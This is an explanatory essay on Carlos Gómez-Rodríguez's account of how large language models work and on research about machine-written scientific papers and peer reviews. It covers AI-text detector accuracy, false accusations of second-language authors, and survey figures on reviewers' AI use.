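# Carlos Gómez-Rodríguez on Large Language Models in Scientific Writing and Peer Review

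## What Gómez-Rodríguez has said about language models in science

Carlos Gómez-Rodríguez is a professor at the Universidade da Coruña (UDC) in Spain and a researcher at CITIC, the university's centre for information and communications technology. He works on natural language processing, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with understanding and producing human language. Much of his work is on parsing, the automatic analysis of sentence structure. The University of Vigo's (UVigo) publication pages list papers he co-wrote in 2009 and 2010 on parsers that cope with errors in their input. UDC's *Publicacións de Carlos Gómez Rodríguez* lists 152 items, the newest from 2024. Most of the recent ones are on parsing and related tools, and a few are on machine-written text. He has held a European Research Council grant. CITIC (2025) describes him as a National Research Award winner and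 credits a project he led with making parsers fast enough to process text on the scale of the web.

His more recent subject is large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. They can write, summarise and answer questions, and scientists can use them to write papers or review other people's.

### Peer review and the pressure to publish

In peer review, other researchers, usually unpaid, check a submitted paper before a journal or conference accepts it. An editor sends the paper to a few specialists, who report on its soundness and originality and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. The editor then decides. The system relies on researchers giving time to each other's work, but their jobs, promotion and funding depend mostly on how much they publish, a pressure that academics call "publish or perish".

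*Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design* (2026) treats this as a commons problem. Each author who submits a paper uses up some of reviewers' limited attention without having to give anything in return. According to the paper, scientific publishing grew by about 47% between 2016 and 2022 while reviewers became less willing to accept invitations, so an editor may have to ask several people to get one report. LLMs add to the strain by making manuscripts easier to draft, and they also make it easy to produce a review that reads well but contains little. This general argument about LLMs and academic incentives is not Gómez-Rodríguez's own.

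Spanish academics face a national version of the pressure in the sexenio, a six-yearly research assessment. Applicants submit five contributions from the period to a committee of ANECA, the national evaluation agency. A pass brings a salary supplement and helps with promotion. Committees long relied heavily on the rank of the journal in which an article appeared. Since the 2023 round, ANECA has asked them to give more weight to the content and influence of the work and to accept a wider range of outputs. Because applicants submit only five contributions, they gain little in the sexenio from publishing more than five papers. The older criteria encouraged academics to publish in highly ranked journals more than to publish many papers, which complicates any argument that Spanish assessment encourages mass-produced papers.

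### From a public lecture to a book chapter

CITIC's *Does AI Understand Us or Just Pretend To?* (2024), published on 22 May, announced that Gómez-Rodríguez would give a lecture for a general audience, "What's Behind the ChatGPT Revolution?", in A Coruña on 5 June. He would then join a panel with technology executives from a bank, a telehealth company and Mobile World Capital. The announcement lists the questions he planned to address, chiefly whether LLMs understand language or only appear to. CITIC, his research centre, wrote it before the event, so it does not show what he told the audience.

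He answered in writing the following February, in *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (Gómez-Rodríguez, 2025), a chapter for a book from the Spanish think tank Funcas. The chapter explains to non-specialists how LLMs work and what follows for their use. He lists academic fraud among the malicious uses of LLMs but places it outside his scope, along with copyright, job losses and the technology's carbon footprint. He does not discuss peer review, publication incentives or AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a machine wrote a text, and he makes no recommendations to journals, universities or funders. His advice is for the person using the model, and it is based on an explanation of how the models work that applies to manuscripts and referee reports as much as to any other text.

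### What the technology made cheap

Gómez-Rodríguez explains that until the late 1980s, experts wrote the rules of language systems by hand, which was expensive and never captured all the exceptions of real speech. Statistical systems then learned from examples instead. A translation program learned from sentences paired with their translations, so nobody had to write a grammar for it. But each system could still do only one job. A program that translated Spanish into English couldn't handle other languages, and a team that wanted summaries had to start again with a new collection of texts and their summaries.

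LLMs removed that limit. They learn from huge quantities of ordinary text that nobody has prepared for a particular task, and a single system can then translate, correct, summarise and answer questions. The user needs no special software or training data, only a request in plain language. On this account, LLMs made competent text of nearly any kind easy to produce.

### How a model produces text

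He starts his explanation of the mechanism with the Markov chain, which the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov described in 1906. In a chain of order *k*, the probability of the next state depends on the previous *k* states. In Gómez-Rodríguez's first example, about the weather, yesterday was cloudy, today is rainy, and past records give probabilities of 0.2 for sun tomorrow, 0.4 for cloud and 0.4 for rain. The model draws tomorrow's weather at random with those probabilities. If it draws rain, the last two days are both rainy, so the probabilities for the day after change to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the model draws again.

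Words can take the place of weather. In a Spanish corpus of one million words, the pair "unidos de" occurs 13 times, as in "Estados Unidos de América". "Norteamérica" follows it seven times, "América" five times and "trabajar" (to work) once. The estimated probability of each continuation is its count divided by 13:

| Word after "unidos de" | Count | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Norteamérica | 7 | 0.5385 |
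| América | 5 | 0.3846 |
| trabajar | 1 | 0.0769 |

The program picks a word with these odds, adds it to the text, moves along by one word and repeats.

Gómez-Rodríguez ran this procedure on a Spanish Bible. With *k* = 1, the output had biblical vocabulary but broken syntax, and it made no sense. With *k* = 3, the grammar was nearly right, but the passage as a whole still made no sense. With *k* = 10, the output read perfectly because it was copied verbatim from the Bible. Almost every sequence of ten words occurs only once in the training text, so the table lists only one continuation for it. More data cannot solve this, because the chance of finding a given sequence falls exponentially with its length, and even all the writing in human history would not give usable estimates for sequences of ten words.

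Neural networks got around the obstacle. They represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words with similar meanings. A neural model trained on "lost control of the plane" therefore also learns something about "lost control of the aeroplane", which a Markov chain does not. The Transformer, a network design from 2017, lets the program relate every word in a passage directly to every other. The third ingredient was data. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), which he converts to between 7 and 10 trillion words, compared with an estimated 16 trillion in all the world's books.

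The objective throughout was to produce a plausible continuation of the text. Gómez-Rodríguez illustrates this with the Tower of Hercules, the Roman lighthouse in A Coruña. He gave the opening words "La torre de Hércules es" to a Spanish version of GPT-2, a small model by current standards. It produced three fluent descriptions that put the tower in Alicante, Palma de Mallorca and Catalonia. BLOOM, a larger model trained on about 200 billion words, placed it in A Coruña and got most other details right, though one version put it on an islet. Nobody had trained BLOOM to be truthful, but accuracy had improved with scale, which surprised researchers in the field.

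The models learned to write grammatical, coherent text first, and became accurate later and less fully. Three samples from each model can only illustrate this order, but it matters to people who read papers professionally. A referee who treats polished prose as a sign of careful work is relying on a quality the models acquired before accuracy.

BLOOM was still erratic. When he asked it "What is the Tower of Hercules?", it answered in two samples but in the third continued with more questions, as an exam paper might. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, in which they show the model examples of good responses and have people rate its answers so that it learns to favour the kind they prefer. He thinks tuning makes a model consistent and can reduce bias but adds no abilities, since the untuned model could already answer questions some of the time.

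### Why he advises against trusting the output

Gómez-Rodríguez uses this mechanism to explain hallucination, the production of plausible text that is false or makes no sense. He denies that hallucination is a malfunction, because developers train a system to produce plausible text and it does so even when it has no correct answer to give. He cites Hicks and colleagues, who borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to truth. He compares the system to a person who will not admit to knowing nothing about a topic and says whatever will get them through the conversation.

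Instruction tuning can reduce hallucination by favouring true statements over false ones. Retrieval-augmented generation can also reduce it by having the model consult a database or another outside source before it answers, so that it less often answers without relevant information. Neither method guarantees accuracy, and Gómez-Rodríguez cites two 2024 papers that call hallucination inevitable. He advises never presuming that what an LLM states is true, and checking it elsewhere whenever the truth matters.

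The word "inevitable" can mislead here, because the claim is that no method removes every error, whether errors are common or rare. A model that invents one fact in ten and a model that invents one in a hundred thousand both hallucinate, but it would be odd to treat them alike. He partly grants this when he writes that the remedies already make the models useful in many situations. The argument is a reason to check a model's text in proportion to what is at stake, but not to think it worse than a hurried human author's text, which also needs checking.

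His second reason for caution is opacity. Nobody can yet explain why an LLM gives one answer and not another, and researchers do not know how its abilities arise as it grows. Users therefore cannot reliably verify an answer by examining how the model produced it. He concludes that nobody should rely on an LLM to make an important decision. Earlier in the chapter, he allows LLMs one role in such decisions, as an assistant that informs the person making the final choice. He also lists overuse among the ethical problems of LLMs, by which he means letting them make sensitive decisions that a person should make.

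Accepting or rejecting a paper is an important decision for its author, so the rule would seem to permit a referee to consult a model but forbid an editor to let one decide. This application is an inference, and some cases are harder. A referee might ask an LLM for a list of weaknesses, agree with all of them and sign the report. A person would formally have made the decision, but a rule about who makes the final decision does not settle whether that person exercised any judgement.

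### The uses he accepts

Gómez-Rodríguez says LLMs do an enormous number of things fairly reliably, including translating, summarising and correcting text, answering questions and writing computer code. Translation and correction alone cover much of what a researcher writing in a second language needs. He makes exceptions for requests that require complex reasoning, very specialised knowledge, recent news or arithmetic. That list described the models of 2024 and is now out of date, since the leading systems reason and calculate well. His advice to verify what the models produce still applies because he based it on how they work, not on that list.

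He also disputes the claim that machine prose must be bland. The writer Ted Chiang had argued in *The New Yorker* that an LLM averages the choices of other writers and so arrives at the least interesting ones. He replies that this misdescribes the mechanism, because the model draws each word from a probability distribution rather than always choosing the most likely one, so unusual words sometimes appear. Raising a setting called temperature can make them more frequent. In the usual formula, each probability *p* becomes *p* to the power 1/*T*, and the results are then rescaled to add up to one. At a temperature *T* of 2, the probabilities after "unidos de" would change from 54, 38 and 8 per cent to about 45, 38 and 17, roughly doubling the chance of the rarest word. This also weakens the common idea that machine text can be spotted by its consistently likely word choices, since a program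 can be set to make unlikely ones.

He supports this by citing his own 2023 study with Williams, in which human judges rated some LLM stories above human-written ones. He adds that the results of later studies varied with the length, genre and language of the texts and the skill of the human writers. This is the chapter's clearest example of him qualifying an earlier result. He still sees no theoretical or empirical reason why machine text must be dull.

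### Whether the models understand

He discusses the question from the 2024 lecture at the greatest length but doesn't answer it. On one side he puts the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues, who call LLMs "stochastic parrots", programs that repeat patterns from their training data without understanding the words. Bender asks readers to imagine someone who knows no Thai, shut in a library of Thai books. With unlimited time, that person might learn which strings of characters follow which, and might even give convincing replies. But the person would never learn what the words mean, because nothing in the library connects them to the world.

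He counters this with an experiment by Li and colleagues on the board game Othello. They trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on lists of moves such as "C3" and "D4". The model was given no human language and no information that a board or two players existed. After training, it suggested legal moves more than 99% of the time. The team also found an internal representation of the 64 squares, and when they altered it, the model's play changed accordingly. Forming a model of the game seems to have been the most efficient way to predict the next move. Gómez-Rodríguez suggests that forming a model of the world a text describes might likewise help predict its next word.

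He calls the Othello result solid evidence within a toy setting, and he is right to limit the claim. Othello has a small board and fixed rules, and each move fully records what happened. A scientific paper describes experiments that may have gone wrong in ways the text never mentions. The disagreement also depends on what "understand" means, which he notes is itself disputed. He warns against describing LLMs as if they had feelings or intentions, and equally against ruling out a word like "reason" for a system whose results often match a person's.

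Gómez-Rodríguez's case for human control rests on bias, hallucination and opacity. All of these could affect a system that understood every word it read, so his case does not depend on whether LLMs understand language. A critic of machine reviewing who argues only that LLMs are parrots has a weaker argument, since better evidence of understanding would remove the objection.

In March 2025, at a Kyoto University workshop on data-oriented approaches to the social sciences and humanities, he presented the first results of a comparison between LLM-generated and human-written texts. The only account is a report from his research centre, CITIC, which paraphrases him. According to the report, he recommended extending the work to more languages and to customised models, and considering the influence of gender. The fast parsers from his earlier project allowed his group to analyse the sentence structure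 of large volumes of both kinds of text.

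## Experiments comparing human and machine writing, and what they mean for detection

In a 2023 study, Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams asked people to judge the quality of stories. Two later studies by his group measure how machine text differs from human text, mostly in grammar, using the same collection of newspaper writing. They show the kinds of differences a detector could use, though neither study tests one.

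### News paragraphs by journalists and by six models

*Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2023) compared opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* with machine-written versions. The journal edition, from August 2024, covers 13,371 articles published between 1 October 2023 and 24 January 2024. The six models were Falcon 7B, Mistral 7B and four sizes of Meta's LLaMA, the largest with 65 billion parameters. All were base models, without instruction tuning, and all were older than the articles, so none could have memorised them. Each model received the headline and the first three words of the journalist's paragraph, then continued for up to 200 tokens.

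The models' sentences varied less in length than the journalists'. In the study, about 12% of the journalists' sentences were longer than 40 words, compared with 5% of the largest LLaMA's. The journalists also used a more varied vocabulary. They averaged 491 different words per 1,000-word block, counting forms such as "go" and "went" as one word, compared with 466 for the largest LLaMA and 424 for Falcon.

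Grammar and emotion differed too. An automatic classifier assigned the emotions, and it labelled more than half of the paragraphs neutral, whoever wrote them.

| Measure | Journalists | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns, share of words | 19.7% | 17.4–17.9% |
| Adjectives, share of words | 7.6% | 6.7–6.9% |
| Pronouns, share of words | 5.3% | 6.1–7.3% |
| Auxiliary verbs, share of words | 3.8% | 5.4–6.0% |
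| Paragraphs expressing fear | 10.8% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Paragraphs expressing disgust | 9.4% | 7.2–8.3% |
| Paragraphs expressing joy | 8.3% | 8.5–9.8% |

One difference is invisible to an ordinary reader. A dependency links a word to the word it modifies or completes, and people tend to keep such pairs close together, probably because long links strain memory. The team scored each sentence with the formula

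Ω = (D_random − D) / (D_random − D_min)

Here D is the total length of the sentence's dependencies, D_random is the expected total if its words were in random order, and D_min is the smallest total its structure allows. A perfectly compact order scores 1, and a random order scores about 0. The journalists' sentences scored noticeably higher than the models', and the six models' scores were almost identical.

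The team acknowledges that the comparison was uneven, because the journalists had a whole article to summarise while the models had a headline and three words. Some of the gap may reflect this difference in information rather than a difference in how people and models write. A fairer test would have asked people to write paragraphs from the headlines alone, but the team judged that too expensive.

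### The same paragraphs under a formal grammar

In *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, Zamaraeva, Flickinger, Bond and Gómez-Rodríguez (2025) analyzed these paragraphs again in finer detail. They used the English Resource Grammar, a computer grammar that linguists wrote by hand, with about 300 sentence constructions and 1,400 classes of word. It can distinguish, for example, "law" as an ordinary noun from "law" as a noun that introduces a clause, as in "There is a law that...". The models used the word often enough, but only the journalists used it in the second way.

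To measure variety, the team used Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is each construction's share of all the constructions in a text. The value rises when a writer uses more constructions, or uses them more evenly. The journalists scored 3.342 and the models between 3.221 and 3.284, a small but statistically reliable gap. For word classes, the journalists scored 4.727, and five of the six models scored higher, up to 4.877. So the common belief that people write more varied text than machines holds for some features of a text but not others.

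In samples of 25,000 sentences, the journalists wrote 1,736 participial clauses ("having tried that"), while the models averaged 1,116. The models wrote more relative clauses (6,721 against 4,929) and more questions (428 against 268). These counts are only suggestive, because no difference remained statistically significant when the team tested the frequent constructions one by one and corrected for the number of comparisons. The team had only nine datasets to compare, which made significance hard to reach.

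The most important result for detection is that journalists differed more from one another in grammar than they did from an LLM. This comparison covered the 12 journalists with more than 100 sentences each in the collection. Zamaraeva and colleagues interpret the LLM as a kind of average human author. If that is right, resemblance to machine text is weak evidence about who wrote something, because the writing of a person with near-average grammar will resemble it too.

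Both studies cover English news, not scientific papers or referee reports, and their models are now old. Researchers who use LLMs today mostly use instruction-tuned ones, which these experiments left out. The figures are therefore unsuitable as a list of signs to look for in a manuscript. The extensions Gómez-Rodríguez proposed in Kyoto would fill some of the gaps, though CITIC does not list scientific writing among them. One of the extensions concerns gender, and the first study had already found that the journalists used 1.71 masculine pronouns for every feminine one, while the LLaMA models used between 1.86 and 1.89.

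### From two collections to one text

A difference that is clear across thousands of texts can be almost useless for identifying who wrote a single text. The classifier found fear in 10.8% of the journalists' paragraphs and 9.3% of the largest LLaMA model's. If an editor picks a paragraph classified as fearful from an equal mixture of the two, the chance that a journalist wrote it is 10.8 / (10.8 + 9.3), or about 54%, which is hardly better than a coin toss. Detectors do far better by combining many such clues, but their result is still a probability.

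Weak clues are more useful for a prevalence estimate, which gives the share of machine-written or machine-edited texts in a large collection without identifying them. Suppose that 12% of sentences in human papers and 5% in machine-written papers are longer than 40 words, and that the figure for this year's submissions is 10%. If *s* is the machine-written share of the sentences, then 0.12 × (1 − *s*) + 0.05 × *s* = 0.10, so *s* is about 29%. The estimate would be wrong if human authors had started to write shorter sentences.

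A verdict on one paper depends on something the detector cannot measure, which is how common machine-written papers are among those it screens. Take another illustration, a detector that catches 80% of machine-written texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, applied to 1,000 submissions:

| Machine-written submissions | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
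| 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 50 | 40 | about 48 | about 46% |

The detector is the same in both rows. When machine-written papers are rare, most of the authors it flags are innocent.

A lower false-positive rate helps, but even a low one can produce more false flags than correct ones when violations are rare. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, imagine a conference with 20,000 submissions and a detector that catches 80% of those that break the rule and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If 5% of submissions break the rule, the detector correctly flags 800 and wrongly flags 190. If only 1% do, it correctly flags 160 and wrongly flags 198. A venue that has not estimated its violation rate therefore cannot tell how likely a flag is to be correct.

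### How well detectors do on papers and reviews

In their survey of earlier research, Gómez-Rodríguez and his co-authors, led by Muñoz-Ortiz, wrote that methods for detecting machine text "are not accurate" and are open to attack. They made the remark in passing and based it on 2023 research, not on a test of their own.

In early tests, existing detectors missed most machine-written peer-review text. Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the potential risks of employing large language models in peer review*, had Claude 2.0 produce reviews, rejection recommendations and other responses for 20 cancer biology manuscripts. GPTZero, a commercial detector, classified 82.8% of the responses as human-written. This result is older than the publication date suggests, since the team used GPTZero in April 2024 and Claude 2.0 dates from 2023. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) tested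 detectors set to wrongly flag 1% of human reviews. Existing detectors caught at most 19% of the machine-written reviews. The paper's own method, which has an LLM review the same manuscript and measures how closely the suspect review resembles the result, caught between 45% and 85%.

The best detectors have since improved a great deal. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, assembled 50,156 reviews. They started from 3,499 human reviews for conferences held in 2017 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. LLMs then wrote new reviews of the same papers, expanded key points from the human reviews, or polished the human reviews without adding content. The table shows the share of reviews that three detectors labelled as AI-generated in the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied prompts.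 Pangram and GPTZero are commercial, and Fast-DetectGPT is open-source.

| Type of review | Pangram | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM, from a basic prompt | 97.0% | 96.0% | 72.1% |
| LLM, expanding a reviewer's key points | 92.6% | 89.4% | 63.1% |
| Human, polished by an LLM | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Human, no LLM | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Commercial detectors can no longer fairly be called "not accurate" at distinguishing wholly machine-written reviews from wholly human ones. Their measured accuracy may be slightly inflated, because the human reviews were public and could have been in their training data.

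Machine-written text is harder to detect in scientific papers, especially mathematical ones. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, removed passages from papers written before ChatGPT and had LLMs fill the gaps. Pangram 4, a newer version, worked from text extracted from the PDFs and detected 69% of the ordinary prose by leading models but only 32% of the proofs. Extraction scrambles formulas and destroys clues in their layout. The team's own detector, SnapJudge, uses an image of the page instead. It detected 93% of the prose and 92% of the proofs while wrongly flagging one human passage in 1,000.

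Detector performance also depends on the field and on which model did the writing. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. However, it classified many AI-rewritten abstracts as fully human, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences, and the rate varied strongly between LLM versions. A journal therefore can't assume that a detector's test results will hold after the next model release.

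Li, Duarte and Li (2026), in *PeerReveal*, used an automatic search to find ways of producing good machine-written reviews that were hard to detect, and built a test of 5,430 reviews from machine learning, the life sciences and the social sciences. Several established open detectors failed the test almost completely at a 1% false-positive rate, though the commercial services Pangram and GPTZero were not tested. Their new detector, also called PeerReveal, splits a review into separate claims and compares them with claims in AI-written reviews of the same paper. It identified 91% of the machine-written reviews and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the human-written ones.

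The 2024 remark has held up better on attacks than on accuracy. Li and colleagues trained a small model to evade detectors, and about half of its reviews got past even PeerReveal at a setting that wrongly flags 5% of human reviews. Evidence on "humanizers", commercial tools that reword machine text to disguise it, is conflicting. In the test by Saha and colleagues, Pangram still labelled 93% of humanized AI reviews as AI-generated or mixed. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that fewer than 4% of machine-rewritten abstracts remained detectable after humanizing. The two studies used different tools and texts, so an editor can't tell from these figures how likely a determined cheat is to escape detection.

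### Light editing and authors writing in a second language

Many venues let authors and reviewers use an LLM to correct their language but not to supply the content. For these venues, the row for polished human reviews matters most. Saha and colleagues point out that a conference the size of NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning meeting, receives over 75,000 reviews, so a 3% error rate could mean 2,250 false accusations. That is an upper bound because it assumes every reviewer polished their reviews this way, but even a tenth as many would be serious for the people accused.

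Their 3% also depends on careful prompts with an instruction to preserve the content. When the prompt left out that instruction, included the manuscript or set a generous word limit, the LLM tended to add points, and Pangram labelled around 20% of the results as AI-generated. Other tests give far higher rates. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram flagged 64% of lightly edited abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and GPTZero flagged 38%, although Pangram had flagged none of the originals.

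Pangram behaved similarly in both tests, although these figures look incompatible with the missed abstracts in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. It flagged between half and four-fifths of human abstracts that an LLM had reworked. That paper counts those flags as successes, while *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* counts them as false positives. Which is right depends on what the journal allows, so improving the detector cannot settle the question.

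The first version of SnapJudge could not distinguish reviews an LLM had polished from those it had written, and flagged many polished ones. Huang and colleagues then trained a version with three labels: human, polished and generated. On the reviews that Saha's team had assembled, it labelled at most 0.4% of the polished ones as generated and caught at least 96% of those an LLM had written. This is much better than the commercial detectors did, and it weakens the claim that nobody can enforce a polishing-only rule. But when Huang's team ran related versions on recent preprints, the "polished" label almost never appeared. The team suspects that researchers' actual use of LLMs goes beyond the clear-cut polishing in the test data, so the low error rate may not carry over to real submissions.

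Authors writing in a second language are most at risk from such errors. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia cite 2023 work by Liang and colleagues, who found that detectors were biased against non-native English writers. Those detectors are now old, and the best current ones may be less biased. Even without this bias, these authors would still be at risk because they have the strongest reason to use an LLM for translation and correction. Huang and colleagues, for example, wrote some passages of the SnapJudge paper in Chinese and had Claude translate them. In tests by Saha's team, LLM translation led to false-positive rates similar to those for polishing, while simple grammar corrections did not.

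Universo Abierto's *El uso de la IA en la comunicación científica* (2026), a summary of an article by David Crotty of the publishing blog *The Scholarly Kitchen*, reports that readers accused the blog of publishing machine-written posts that its staff had written and edited themselves. Crotty fears that reviewers who once marked researchers down for imperfect English will now mark them down for English that seems too smooth.

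Gómez-Rodríguez accepts some uses of LLMs, including translation and correction. A researcher in A Coruña could draft a paper in Spanish, have an LLM translate it, and then check every sentence of the translation, as his chapter advises, and a detector might still flag the result. With only a score, the researcher would have nothing specific to answer. Drafts and the Spanish original would be better evidence of who did the work.

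## Machine-written papers and reviews in practice, and how institutions have responded

In his chapter, Gómez-Rodríguez explains why fluent text has become easy to produce, but he does not predict how many papers researchers will write with language models. Others have tried to measure this use, mostly by estimating its prevalence.

### More preprints, and a weaker sign of quality

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review. They appeared between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). To infer LLM use, the team had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the word frequencies of the originals and the rewrites. It counted authors as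 "adopters" permanently from their first later abstract that looked enough like the rewrites. The team then compared adopters' output before and after that date with that of similar non-adopters. It left out core AI research, which was growing quickly anyway.

LLM adoption was associated with 36% more preprints on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. The increase was largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43% on arXiv and about 89% on the other two servers. For researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, it ranged from 24% on arXiv to 46% on SSRN. This fits the idea that LLMs give the most help to researchers who find it hardest to write in English.

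These figures are per adopter, so they overstate the growth of the whole literature. If 30% of authors adopted LLMs and each posted 36% more papers, the total would rise by about 11%. The figures also do not prove that LLMs caused the increase. Someone who posts more papers gives the detector more chances to flag one, so a productive period can determine when they are counted as an adopter. The team acknowledges this problem, and also that the detector misses authors who edit LLM text heavily. The data end before the arrival of models that reason and do research, so the effect may well be larger now.

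The team also asked whether elaborate writing still indicates good research. It measured complexity with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which falls as sentences and words get longer, and judged quality by whether a preprint from 2023 or later had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM use, but a worse chance among LLM-assisted papers. The same pattern appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. This second test matters because good papers at slow journals would count as failures in the first.

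Editors can therefore no longer use sophisticated prose as a rough filter. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely on the author's reputation and university instead, which would undo some of the benefit LLMs have brought to outsiders. More encouragingly, they found that adopters cited more books, and that their references were slightly newer and no more concentrated on famous papers.

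### What one journal received

As the AI task force of the management journal *Organization Science*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) could see what happens when papers reach an editor, which preprint servers do not show. In *More Versus Better*, they examined 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026, scoring each abstract with Pangram and following the papers through the journal. Submissions were 42% higher in 2024 and 2025 than in 2022 and 2023, excluding the final December of each period. The table covers submissions since ChatGPT's release.

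| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Papers with light LLM use did as well as those with almost none. Papers with heavy use did poorly, which the team thinks was because editors were reacting to the quality of the papers rather than recognising LLM use. However, when the team compared papers by the same author, the AI score no longer predicted the decision. Heavy LLM use may mostly be a sign of authors whose papers would have done poorly anyway.

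Gartenberg and colleagues attribute nearly all the growth in submissions to AI-generated writing, which is a stronger claim than the data support. Submissions with little or no AI text fell over the same period, so some of the AI-assisted papers must be ones that researchers would otherwise have written without AI. Gartenberg's team also reports a decline in "writing quality", by which they mainly mean a lower Flesch score. Kusumegi's team treated a low Flesch score as a traditional mark of serious work. Both teams found that LLMs make academic prose harder to read, but they disagree about whether readers used to reward that.

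### The load on reviewers and editors

A venue that receives 10,000 submissions and wants three reviews of each needs 30,000 reviews. If submissions rise by 50%, it needs 45,000, but the LLMs that helped write the extra papers have not added any qualified referees. Large conferences work at this scale. ICLR 2026 had 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews, almost four per paper, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*.

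Many journals reject a large share of submissions before review, but the calculation assumes that every submission goes to reviewers. At the rates in the table, about 5,600 of the original 10,000 papers would go to reviewers, requiring about 16,900 reports. If the 5,000 extra papers were all heavily machine-written, only about 1,500 of them would go to reviewers, requiring another 4,600 reports. Reviewers' work would then grow by 27% rather than 50%, while editors would have 50% more papers to screen.

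*Organization Science* had to expand from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60, all volunteers. Some deputies now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. Recruiting kept individual workloads roughly stable, but a small journal or one in a small field may be unable to do the same.

### Whether incentives are the cause

"Publish or perish" is much older than LLMs, so it cannot alone explain a rise that began around 2023. More plausibly, it determines who uses the new tools to submit more. Gartenberg and colleagues tested this with a list of 24 leading business journals that the University of Texas at Dallas began using in 2005 to rank business schools. Some schools published much more in those journals afterwards, which the team took as a sign that these schools reward such publications. The team matched 48 of them with 48 other schools that had similar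 records before 2005, and compared how the two groups' submissions changed after ChatGPT appeared.

The schools that had responded to the list increased their submissions by 0.10 papers a month more than the others, or a little over one extra paper per school each year. All of the difference came from abstracts with AI scores above 15%. When the team left out mainland China and Hong Kong, the difference shrank to 0.07 papers a month and became statistically weaker.

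This is better evidence than timing alone, but it does not show that incentives produce worthless papers. More than half of the difference came from papers in the 15–30% band, which did at least as well with editors as human-written ones. The schools may also differ in other ways, such as how quickly their staff adopt new software, and the team calls its measure of incentives noisy.

The result is relevant to Spain, where the older sexenio criteria favoured journal rank over the number of papers. The Dallas list also rewards rank, yet the schools that responded to it submitted more papers. When a journal accepts few submissions and each attempt takes less work than it used to, even someone who needs only one acceptance has reason to submit more often. Nobody has run the same test on Spanish universities.

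### How many reviews are machine-written

Lluís Montoliu, a research professor at Spain's National Biotechnology Centre, wrote in *Ciencia con IA* in September 2026 that AI systems, not people, now carry out more than half of the reviews of scientific papers (Montoliu, 2026). In the English version, Science Media Centre's *Science with AI*, he bases this on figures in *Nature*, according to which the use of AI for evaluating papers rose from 15% in 2023 to over 50% in 2025.

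The later figure appears to come from a survey of 1,645 researchers that the publisher Frontiers ran in May and June 2025, although Montoliu does not name the survey. *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025) reports that 53% of reviewers use AI tools. Briefly's *More than half of researchers now use AI for peer review*, a summary of *Nature*'s report, describes a survey of about the same size covering 111 countries. Another Frontiers article, *AI in peer review* (2025), says more carefully that 53% of reviewers "have tried" AI, mostly to polish their reports, summarise parts of a manuscript or organise their comments. Only about 19% use it to examine methods, statistics or the logic of an argument.

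The survey therefore counted people who had used AI, not reviews that AI had written. If 100 reviewers each write ten reviews a year and 53 of them have used an LLM, the share of reviews involving an LLM could range from 5.3%, if each of the 53 used it once, to 53%, if they used it every time. Even then, the LLM might only have corrected their English. Other surveys give lower figures. IOP Publishing found in 2025 that 32% of its respondents in the physical sciences had used generative AI when reviewing, and a 2024 survey by the publisher Wiley put the share at 12%.

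Direct measurements of reviews exist for a few venues. Russo Latona and colleagues estimated that at least 15.8% of reviews for ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted. For ICLR 2026, Pangram, which sells the detector it used, classified 21% of reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. The 15.8% and 21% figures are not comparable, because the first includes reviews that an LLM only helped with. Some of the 21% may also have begun as a reviewer's own notes, since Pangram sometimes classifies loosely polished reviews as fully AI-generated. At *Organization Science*, more than 30% of reviews showed some AI use by early 2026.

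The claim that AI is involved in more than half of reviews is roughly right for one machine-learning conference, whose reviewers are unusually familiar with the technology. No measurement supports the stronger claim that AI carries out more than half of all reviews.

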